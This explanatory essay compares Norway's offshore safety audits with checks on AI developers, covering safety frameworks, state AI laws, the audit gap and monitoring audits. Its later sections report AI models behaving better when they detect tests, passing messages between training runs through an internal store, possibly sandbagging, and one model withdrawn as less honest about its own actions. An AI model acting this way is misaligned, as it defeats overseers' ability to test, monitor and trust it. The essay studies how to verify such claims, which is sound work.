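Norway's Office of the Auditor General (2019) investigated how well the regulator, then called the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA), did this between 2013 and 2017. The Office's staff searched the PSA's archive, built a database of 582 audit reports and reviewed 95 cases in which people had reported concerns. They also interviewed officials, companies, unions and employers' associations, with help from two outside professors. They studied four cases in depth: the Goliat production platform, the drilling rig *Songa Endurance*, and the onshore plants at Nyhamna and Mongstad. They picked these for their risk and importance, so the cases cannot show how often the same problems occurred elsewhere.

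Goliat, run by Eni Norge, was the first platform to produce oil in the Barents Sea. Its designers enclosed the processing equipment to protect it from the cold, so leaking gas can build up to a dangerous concentration faster than on an open platform. Anything that might make a spark therefore needs especially strict control. The PSA had found problems with this control in 2012, 2013 and 2014.

Eni applied for consent to start operating in February 2015. The workers' safety representatives attached a statement warning that Eni's system listed unfinished jobs as complete. In June the PSA confirmed that Eni had marked some of the PSA's earlier findings on cranes and materials handling as corrected without correcting them. An audit in September found nine nonconformities in the electrical systems, including incomplete control of ignition sources.

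In December the PSA asked Eni for documents showing that all the safety systems had been tested and worked. Unusually, it also asked Equinor, which owned 35% of the field, for its own assessment. Eni replied with a plan of the work still to do. On 19 January 2016 the PSA granted consent on condition that Eni completed the work and Equinor carried out its check.

In a report dated 12 February, Equinor said that a lot of work remained and that people at Eni disagreed about how far the survey of ignition sources had got. The PSA did not ask for the report. It held a meeting at which the companies described their progress, but it did not check that Eni had met the conditions. On 11 March both companies confirmed in writing that Goliat was ready, and production began the next day.

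In September 2017, after workers reported concerns about the electrical system, the PSA audited it again and still found inadequate control of ignition sources. Production had already stopped for maintenance, and the PSA ordered Eni not to restart it until Eni had surveyed the motors that might cause a spark and dealt with the risk. By then the platform had been in service for a year and a half. This time inspectors went on board in November to check that the work had been done, and production did not resume until December.

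The Auditor General called the PSA's failure to check before granting consent "very reprehensible", the third most severe of its four grades of criticism. Eni, Equinor and the safety representatives told the auditors that the consent had been reasonable given what people knew at the time. But when the PSA granted consent, it already knew that Eni's list of completed work was unreliable, so it had good reason not to accept another written assurance.

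### Closing findings on trust

The PSA normally closed a finding when it trusted that the company had "identified, planned or implemented" enough measures, so a plan could suffice. It usually based this judgment on a letter. The auditors found that companies on Goliat and at Mongstad had reported breaches as corrected when they had not corrected them. The PSA issued five orders to Eni over Goliat and followed up only two with an inspection or audit.

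At Mongstad, the PSA knew about recurring gas leaks and a large maintenance backlog, but when it audited the maintenance system in 2016, it did not check the condition of the plant. A serious gas leak followed later that year. Equinor, which ran the plant, found in its own investigation that it had not dealt with all the maintenance breaches the PSA had identified between 2010 and 2012.

Orders did not always work either. On *Songa Endurance* in 2016, gas escaping from a well threw equipment weighing two to three tonnes several metres across the drill floor. It was one of five serious incidents in Equinor's operations since 2004 with many of the same underlying causes. After incidents in 2010, 2012 and 2016, the PSA ordered Equinor to work out why its earlier measures had failed.

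*Vedlegg 5 Petroleumstilsynet* (2020), by the environmental campaign group Bellona, describes a similar problem at Equinor's gas plant on the island of Melkøya. It quotes a 2012 PSA audit, which noted that Equinor had closed and approved an action on explosion risk without recording any specific measure to reduce it. According to Bellona, the PSA found in 2017 that the plant still lacked control of possible ignition sources.

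On Goliat, audits that included a check on the platform or in the shipyard found three nonconformities on average, while audits without a physical check found 0.5. Timing may explain part of the gap, because many of the audits without a physical check took place early in the project, when there was little or nothing to inspect and Eni could still change the design. Even so, the figures suggest that an audit based only on documents and interviews is weak evidence that an operator has fixed something.

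The PSA rarely went beyond persuasion. Between 2013 and 2017 it issued 25 orders, some of them after incidents, and suspended operations once, on Goliat. It imposed no fines and reported no cases to the police. Its officials considered orders the most effective tool and thought the fines available for breaches were too small to affect companies with such large cash flows. The auditors found that the PSA generally followed up incidents and reports of concern well.

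### The regulator's reply and later changes

The Petroleum Safety Authority (2019) replied that Goliat had been unusually demanding and did not represent its normal work. The responsible minister said much the same about all four cases. The Auditor General answered that the PSA had followed these facilities more closely than most. If the regulator missed false close-outs despite this attention, it could easily have missed them elsewhere, though better-run companies may have submitted fewer.

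The PSA also had a reason for trusting companies. Until 1985 Norway had detailed rules and a regulator that concentrated on inspection, and according to the PSA, companies did no more than satisfy the inspectors. The present system is meant to make companies take responsibility for their own safety. This is a good reason not to inspect everything, but a weaker reason to accept the word of a company that has already given a false assurance.

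The PSA's director general, Anne Myhrvold, accepted part of the criticism. She promised to check more often that companies had closed nonconformities, demand firmer documentation from them, and use orders and shutdowns more deliberately. A committee of the Norwegian parliament (Stortinget, 2019) visited Mongstad and held a public hearing on the report. In its annual report, *Årsrapport 2019*, the regulator, Havtil, said it was spending more time offshore, examining issues more thoroughly, finding more, and checking more often that companies had corrected nonconformities.

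The ministry made this a standing requirement in its instructions for 2021, *Tildelingsbrev 2021 Petroleumstilsynet*. The PSA had to have a system for checking that companies obey orders and close nonconformities within a reasonable time, use its full range of sanctions, and act more strictly as the danger increased. The regulator is now called Havtil, and *Instruks for Havindustritilsynet 2025* (2025) extends its responsibilities beyond petroleum to offshore renewable energy, seabed minerals, and carbon dioxide transport and storage. These documents are evidence of new policies and, by the regulator's own account, more checking, but they do not establish whether false close-outs have become less common.

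### Repeat the test that failed

An operator can also close a finding by completing an action that leaves the hazard unchanged. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae argue in *Audit masquerade* (2024) that audits can provide comfort rather than treatment for serious safety problems. For example, if an auditor responds to a slow valve by asking for a better procedure, the operator can write one and the auditor can mark the action complete while the valve still takes 40 seconds.

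Blewett and O'Keeffe's *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (2011) makes the related criticism that safety management audits have become a ritual. The failures it lists include producing paperwork just for the audit and pursuing a good score instead of a safe workplace.

Changing a document is sometimes the right remedy. At the site where corroded bolts let acid escape, the inspection procedure had left out flanges, so it needed rewriting. Reviewers learn more by asking whether a corrective action would change the result of the test that produced the finding than by counting how many actions change documents. That count does not show how many actions were useless.

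This suggests a simple rule for close-out: keep the finding open until someone has repeated the test that failed and it has passed.

| Finding | Action that could leave the hazard unchanged | Action that could remove it | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valve takes 40 seconds to close. | Rewrite the test procedure. | Replace the worn part. | Trigger the detector and time the closure. |
| A technician does not know what to do about a slow valve. | Email the procedure to everyone. | Practise the response with each shift. | Put the same question to technicians on another shift. |
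| Nobody has checked some of the motors for ignition risk. | Mark the survey as complete. | Inspect the motors and replace unsafe ones. | Pick motors at random and examine them. |

The new test must follow a repair, start at the same point as the old test and use the same limit. Someone other than the person who made the repair should witness the test. The crews who retested failed pipeline valves until they passed did not meet the first requirement, because they changed nothing between tests. A valve that sticks on half of its attempts, independently each time, will pass a single retest half the time but five in a row only about 3% of the time. For an intermittent fault, the operator should therefore agree the number of attempts beforehand and record them all. Another test some months later would show whether the repair had lasted.

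When a repair will take months, the regulator can accept a plan and a deadline, provided it records the finding as open and checks that temporary precautions are in place. If the operator changes the safety case instead of the valve, the checker should repeat the fire calculations with the new figure, because the valve could pass a test against the relaxed limit even if that limit were unsafe.

No regulator could attend every retest. The Norwegian audits produced 1,268 nonconformities in five years, or about 250 a year. A regulator with that many could leave most retests to operators and independent verifiers and recheck a random tenth itself, or about 25 a year. If 10% of close-outs were false and the regulator could recognise each false one it checked, it would have a 93% chance of finding at least one in 25 checks (1 − 0.9^25). Over several years, it could also use the results to estimate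 how common false close-outs are, which it could not do from four hand-picked cases.

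## Who may check an AI developer's safety documents

AI developers also write documents about how they control dangerous systems, and some laws now require them to follow what they wrote. A safety framework, which the developer publishes, states the risks it tracks and the safeguards it will apply. A model report, often called a system card, gives the test results and safeguards for one model. A developer can also write a safety case, which argues that a model is safe enough. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish frameworks and model reports but not safety cases, so a developer can comply without making that argument.

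### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks, broadly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles models that evade oversight inside the company.

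The words "comply with" create something close to the offshore duty to conform. If a developer commits in its framework to testing every new model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, skipping the test breaks the law. If it commits to the test only "where appropriate", skipping it may be legal. An offshore assessor could refuse a safety case that vague, but a Californian framework doesn't need anyone's acceptance, so a developer risks little by promising less.

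A developer can also relax its framework before telling the public, because it has 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it. The wording seems to allow a developer to drop the biological test on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and publish the change on 31 March. An offshore operator would need the regulator to accept a significant change before making it.

Under California's SB 53, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law does not set up inspections, so the state would probably learn about a skipped test from a whistleblower, an incident or an investigation by the Attorney General. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, unlike New York's law, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

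Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers also may not make them about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A large developer faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, the same maximum as for breaking its own framework, and only the Attorney General can sue for it (Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025)). Any company large enough to face this penalty has more than $1 million in revenue every 18 hours. Late changes to the bill lowered the cap from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

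*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the means to verify the companies' claims. The disclosure duties are much more developed than the means of verification, and the report concludes that California needs a stronger system of outside evaluation.

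### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires a safety framework and bans false statements, in terms almost identical to California's. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*).

The legislature first passed a version closer to the offshore model. That version, which Counsel Stack reproduces, gave officials access to a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions federal law required. It also barred some deployments and required developers to record their tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. Amendments in 2026 replaced that text and reduced the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the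 RAISE Act*).

New York has kept a useful rule-making power that California's law lacks. Under New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a new state office known as DIGIT may write rules that require developers to report more information and submit their frameworks. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they operate a frontier model in the state, but this lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, not evidence about safety.

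The office is still small. In September 2026, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported the office's first full-time hire, although other state staff were already working on the law and more were due to join. A new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers will not choose this evaluator, which is an advantage, but the Act does not entitle it to examine an unreleased model. The Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit in November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

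### Illinois

Illinois requires the most checking of the three. From 2028, SB 315 requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all "materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result.

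The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, assesses the developer's internal controls and explains how the audit was done. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. Lawmakers exempted any full reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so they seem to have expected officials to obtain some.

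An auditor with this access should be able to discover that a developer skipped a promised biological test. But the audit covers compliance, not whether the promises were good enough, so a developer that promises little and does it can pass. The explicit right of access also covers materials rather than interviews. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents can be as useless as none. He was speaking to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

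Only the Attorney General can enforce the Illinois law, which has the same maximum penalties as New York's (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026)).

Illinois and New York both require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the definition leaves out most near misses. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that, outside of testing, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. By contrast, offshore operators must report dangerous occurrences even when nobody is hurt.

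### The European Union

The EU AI Act comes closer to offshore inspection. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, document how they meet these duties in a safety framework and a report on each model, and send both to the European Commission's AI Office. Developers that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply.

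A model can go on sale without the AI Office having accepted either document. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. If a developer supplies incorrect or misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

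### Voluntary promises and federal powers

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. According to National Law Review, the accord describes four layers of checking: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board that makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord is not legally binding. It does not set qualifications for the outside evaluators, specify what they should test or require anyone to publish their reports.

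A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences if a company lies about keeping it. US federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer-protection agency, has long used that ban against companies that broke their published privacy policies. It could treat a false claim about safety testing the same way, and it can demand documents and testimony while it investigates. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order, and breaking that order does bring fines. These powers apply to what a company tells people, so it is harder for the FTC to act against a developer that says nothing about a risk.

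DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that developers hire to audit them.

### Comparison with the offshore duty to conform

| Rules | Must anyone accept the document? | Who can check practice? | Maximum cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore law | Yes, before production starts | The regulator's inspectors, on board, and an independent verifier | Prosecution |
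| California | No | No standing inspector | $1 million per violation |
| New York | No, though developers must register | No standing inspector, but a state office can require more reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | No | From 2028, an auditor whom the developer chooses | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU | No | The Commission or its experts, with access to the model | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
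| White House accord | No | An outside evaluator whom the company chooses | None under the accord |

All three states have adopted the duty to conform, but not the acceptance and inspection that support it offshore. There is a reasonable case for leaving out acceptance at this stage. *Trust but Verify* warns that rules written too early could entrench ineffective policies, and a regulator that approved a framework before anyone knew what a good one looked like might give it undeserved authority. These concerns are a much weaker argument against inspection, because a state can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised without knowing what an ideal framework looks like.

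### The audit gap

Even an inspector with legal powers may be unable to verify some claims about a model. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call the shortfall in access the "audit gap". They use five levels of access:

1. Behavioural: the evaluator sends the model prompts and reads its answers.
2. Outside-the-box: the evaluator also reads documents about the model.
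3. Grey-box: the evaluator sees some of the model's internal workings, such as its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.
4. White-box: the evaluator has the full model, its training data and the details of its training.
5. State-embedded: officials use legal powers to get privileged access.

For each rule, *A* is the level of access that the evidence it accepts depends on, and *V* is the level that independent evaluators can routinely get. The gap runs from *V* up to *A*. A rule is green if *V* is at least as high as *A*, amber if *V* is lower but a secure access arrangement could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access or tools that evaluators do not yet use at scale.

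Seth and Sankarapu base *V* on the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025 between developers and four evaluators: the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI. These evaluators mostly tested how the models behaved. Apollo also received documents, and the UK institute had grey-box access to some models.

The paper works through California's SB 53 like this:

1. The law requires a report on catastrophic risks, and reports of serious incidents.
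2. The risk report means something only if the developer can tell whether its model has dangerous abilities or might escape control.
3. The law accepts the developer's own account as evidence.
4. That account assumes behavioural testing and documents, the two lowest levels of access.
5. The rating is red, because outsiders cannot confirm from answers and documents that a model has no hidden objectives.

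The last two steps are inconsistent. If *A* is only behavioural testing and documents, some evaluators already have that access, and the gap should be small or absent. A diagram in the same paper places California's requirement at grey-box level or above, which would explain the red rating. So the rating makes sense only if *A* means the access needed to verify the claim, rather than the access needed for the evidence the law accepts. Seth and Sankarapu are also wrong that SB 53 has no civil penalties, and they considerably overstate what it requires. Developers must summarise their risk assessments, but they don't have to prove that a model has no hidden objectives.

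The idea is more useful when applied to one claim at a time:

| Claim | Access needed | Outsiders' usual access | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can carry out a certain cyberattack. | Behavioural | Behavioural | Green |
| The developer ran every test its framework promised. | Internal records, and preferably staff | Behavioural, sometimes with documents | Amber |
| The model has no hidden objectives. | At least grey-box | Behavioural, sometimes with documents | Red |

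The Illinois audit should close much of the gap for the second claim but little of it for the third. A model that conceals an objective whenever someone tests it gives the same answers as a model without that objective, so a behavioural test cannot distinguish the two.

Grey-box access helps but is not conclusive. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's activations. It caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, such a classifier would flag about ten honest answers for every deceptive one.

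Developers are reluctant to hand over a model's internal numbers, partly because someone could steal them. Seth and Sankarapu suggest that evaluators repeat the developer's analysis inside a secure computing environment that keeps the model sealed. They think this is feasible for models with up to about 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), but that a full analysis of the largest models is not yet feasible.

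### Assurance levels

An "independent audit" could mean a week of sending prompts to a model or a year of reading a developer's internal records. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and more than 30 co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish between such audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes Level 1 as roughly the situation in January 2026, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models, and Level 4 as "treaty-grade", meaning strong enough for countries to rely on in an international agreement.

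If every audit report stated its level, readers would have some idea how much weight to give it. But an audit can be thorough about the wrong thing, so a report should also name the claims the auditor checked. An Illinois auditor, for example, may see far more of a developer's records than a typical level 1 evaluator, yet has no explicit duty to test a model.

Brundage published the scale when he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it was seeking for a staff of 14. Its donors include an AI insurance company and employees of leading AI developers. Brundage expects insurers to demand audits before they cover AI companies or businesses that depend on AI, which could spread auditing without new laws.

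### The dispute over private auditors

The main argument for private auditors is that governments lack the staff and expertise. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, and a state office that is still hiring could not provide that for several developers at once. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed that governments set the required outcomes and license private organisations to check whether developers achieve them. The non-profit Fathom promotes a similar scheme, in which developers that volunteer for certification gain some protection from lawsuits. Supporters hope that competition between auditors will produce better tests.

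Competition among auditors could make them more lenient. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares the proposed auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one refused the top rating, they could go to a more lenient one. Like the proposed auditors, the agencies were certified by the government, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were too small to threaten them. Scholl adds that many of an AI developer's customers may not want a strict auditor, since much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

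Illinois bars a developer from paying an auditor more for a favourable report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year. Assigning auditors at random would prevent that. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve testing. It need not, because the experiment in Gujarat assigned auditors at random and still rewarded the accurate ones. Back-checks like those in Gujarat could show whether a developer ran a promised test, but would work much less well for claims about hidden objectives.

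Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have access similar to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could redact sensitive or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The arrangement would give outsiders far more access than most have had, including the contact with staff that Chiodo wants. But Chiodo and Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, both distrust the redactions. Chiodo also told Krywko that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with employees will find it hard to criticise them, and Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

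Public inspectors would have these ties too, because there are few experts. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI and a third at the California office that receives developers' risk summaries. Such moves spread expertise, but they also mean an inspector may be checking a former colleague or a future employer.

States are starting to regulate AI auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, reports that California will develop standards for AI auditors and bar unregistered ones, and that Virginia is studying a licensing system. Registration can keep out incompetent firms, but a developer can still pick the most lenient of the competent ones.

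The strongest arguments on each side concern different parts of the job. Private firms may be the only ones with enough people to do the technical work, but that doesn't justify letting developers choose them or edit what the regulator sees. A state could assign the auditor, set the fee and receive the full report, while the public gets a redacted version. New York already charges large developers a share of the cost of running its AI law, and with an amendment it could collect auditors' fees the same way.

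## Testing AI safety claims against practice

Suppose an AI developer claims in its safety case that its model cannot break into another company's computers. That may be true when the model can only answer questions, but false when it can run code on the internet for a week. For an AI system, the "site" to inspect is therefore everything that affects what the model can do.

| Part of the site | What the checker should record | A change that could make an old test misleading |
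|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and when its training ended | Further training makes the model better at hacking. |
| Tools | Internet access, the ability to run code, memory between tasks | A team connects the model to its code repository. |
| Safeguards | Monitors, sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and their settings | An engineer makes a monitor less sensitive to cut false alarms. |
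| Staff | Who answers alerts, and how quickly | Nobody covers the night shift any more. |
| Deployment setting | Who uses the model, and for what | Use spreads from ten researchers to the whole company. |

AI systems change much faster than offshore platforms, whose operators may go five years between thorough reviews. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, lists three major releases by OpenAI in about three months: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, blame the pace of change for some of the gaps in evidence about safeguards, because it makes realistic evaluation difficult.

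A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model breaks a rule in 2% of runs when it does not detect a test and in 0.1% when it does. If it detects 80% of tests, the measured rate will be 0.48% (0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2%), about a quarter of the 2% rate in real use. Running more tests would make the measurement more precise but would not correct this error, so it would be better to compare the test results with records of real use. *Safety Systems*, OpenAI's index of its safety research, includes a study of such gaps between evaluation and everyday use.

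Other parts of checking are easier for AI than for offshore equipment. Getting 299 test results from one valve would take about 150 years, but a checker might run an agent (a model that carries out tasks using tools) 299 times in an afternoon. Computers can also record every prompt, answer and action. But the runs must be independent, and agents can prevent this by leaving each other notes. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes OpenAI models in training that passed messages between separate runs through Artifactory, an internal software store. If later runs copied the first one's answer to a test, 299 passes would provide little more evidence than one.

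### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. DeepMind's argument has three steps:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need to be as good as the best humans at acting undetected, and would need at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
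2. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on tests of these abilities, so it lacks at least one of them.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They first read it separately and listed their concerns, so that they would not influence one another. They then examined the argument using Assurance 2.0, a method of building and examining safety cases in which reviewers search for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn the conclusion. They worked out for themselves how the model might cause harm, assessed the test results and wrote three counter-cases arguing that the safety case did not justify deployment.

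Their most basic finding was that the case did not define the system. It did not specify whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also included tools, long-term memory and guardrails. It covered "internal deployment" without identifying which teams would use the model or for what purpose. Google has about 185,000 employees, including those who maintain Search, Android and Chrome. A model that a few researchers use for experiments is much less dangerous than one that can change software on billions of phones.

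DeepMind's safety case relied on oversight during use but did not specify what that oversight involved. DeepMind reasoned that people working under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar supervision would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers answered that a model can work faster than a person and produce more than anyone can read, and that human supervisors get tired and come to trust automated systems too much.

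The reviewers also gave two counterexamples from ordinary companies. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own thresholds, including a loss of more than $1 billion. Only the CrowdStrike case meets that standard, but one case is enough to refute a claim that such harm cannot happen. The harm occurred without stealth, because CrowdStrike's ordinary controls let the update through.

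Another weakness was in keeping the safety case up to date. If a model stays below DeepMind's alert threshold for a dangerous ability, DeepMind assumes that any model it develops before the next regular test is also safe in that respect. But developers want their models to understand their situation, because this makes them more useful. DeepMind was therefore working to improve this ability, even though its absence was part of what made the model safe. The reviewers wanted the case to state what behaviour would invalidate it.

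They rated the test results as moderate evidence that the model did badly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it would lack the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had also not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

The reviewers assessed only the written safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers did not see how its staff used the model. There may be an unpublished system description and hazard analysis. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to make a deployment decision or had written it as research. The reviewers judged it as if a deployment depended on it, which is a harsh standard for a research paper. They praised its clarity and attributed the gaps to the state of the field, not to DeepMind in particular.

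A checker with access could start with the missing definition. DeepMind could list every internal use of the model, with the tools and permissions each team gave it, and the checker could compare that list with the test conditions. The comparison would also have to be quick, because a three-month review that began when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July would have finished after GPT-6 Astra came out.

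### Safety cases and staged reviews at OpenAI

OpenAI began using safety cases in 2026. On 29 September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines say that several senior people, such as the head of a research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case for a training run, and that any one of them should be able to veto it. The managers in charge of the run should also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

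OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a process that runs from training to release. Models start in sandboxes with no live internet access, then go to employees for practical work, and finally to the public. A model must pass a safety review before each move. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on containment and monitoring. Once people start using the model, OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour.

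These stages resemble the hold points that Britain's nuclear regulator can set, except that the reviewers are part of the company. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI sometimes refuses to proceed, which is one sign that the reviews have force. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought OpenAI's plan for safety cases might not be enough, but would be far ahead of current practice if the company fully carried it out.

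A checker can test whether a company is following its safety case. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for authorising and stopping research jobs. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), researchers must link every job that uses agents to an approved safety case. However, a single vague safety case could satisfy that rule for thousands of very different jobs. The checker should therefore pick some jobs at random and compare the model, tools and network access in each with those in its safety case.

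OpenAI also claims that Control Room can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. This resembles the shut-down valve on the gas platform and has a similar timing problem, because the 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the instruction to stop. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aimed in August to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then had another 30 minutes to decide whether the alert was false before they were expected to pause the activity. If those limits still apply, OpenAI could meet all of them while the job carried on for an hour. A test of the full loop would begin with an agent doing something harmless but forbidden and end when the model stopped producing output.

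Control Room should also refuse all requests if it fails. The checker can test this by switching Control Room off during a planned exercise, and by trying to run a job without an identification number.

### An audit of monitoring records

Suppose a developer claims that "every internal agent run is monitored". The auditor and developer first agree on what this means. They define a run as any job in which a model uses tools, and they count it as monitored only if a monitor receives the full record of the run while it is still going. They set the period at one month.

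The auditor then gets a list of 40,000 runs from the system that allocates computing power and a list of 38,800 from the monitoring system. The auditor matches them by identification number, because comparing only the totals could hide errors. In this case each monitoring record matches a different run, which leaves 1,200 runs, or 3%, without a monitoring record. If 300 of the monitoring records had been duplicates, the totals would have been the same, but 1,500 runs would have had no record.

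The next step is to find out what happened in the 1,200 runs.

| Runs | Explanation | Does it contradict the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | The job crashed before the model produced any output. | No, once the logs confirm it. |
| 380 | One team's computers had no connection to the monitor. | Yes |
| 120 | Nobody can explain them. | Treat them as unmonitored until somebody can. |

The claim is false because at least 380 working agents ran without a monitor. The auditor should also check how much those agents did, since a few hundred long runs with access to important systems may matter more than thousands of short ones.

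Comparing complete records is much better here than sampling. A random sample of 25 runs has only a 53% chance of including at least one of the 1,200 unmonitored runs (1 − 0.97^25). A sample of 100 has a 95% chance, but would contain about three of them on average, too few to show that one team was responsible for a large share. If only four of the 40,000 runs had escaped monitoring, a sample of 100 would have about a 1% chance of including any of them. The full comparison would find all four, and a computer could probably do it in seconds.

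Comparing the two lists would still miss a run that appeared on neither. To look for such runs, the auditor can add up the computing time for the 40,000 runs and other known jobs, then compare it with the total use of the machines. If the machines worked for 1,000,000 hours and the known work accounts for only 940,000, somebody has to explain the other 60,000.

A run may also have a monitoring record even though the monitor did not examine it properly. The auditor should plant harmless rule violations in ordinary runs, without telling the people who answer the alerts, and count how often somebody responds. This test has to use a sample of runs, because the developer can't stage a violation in every one.

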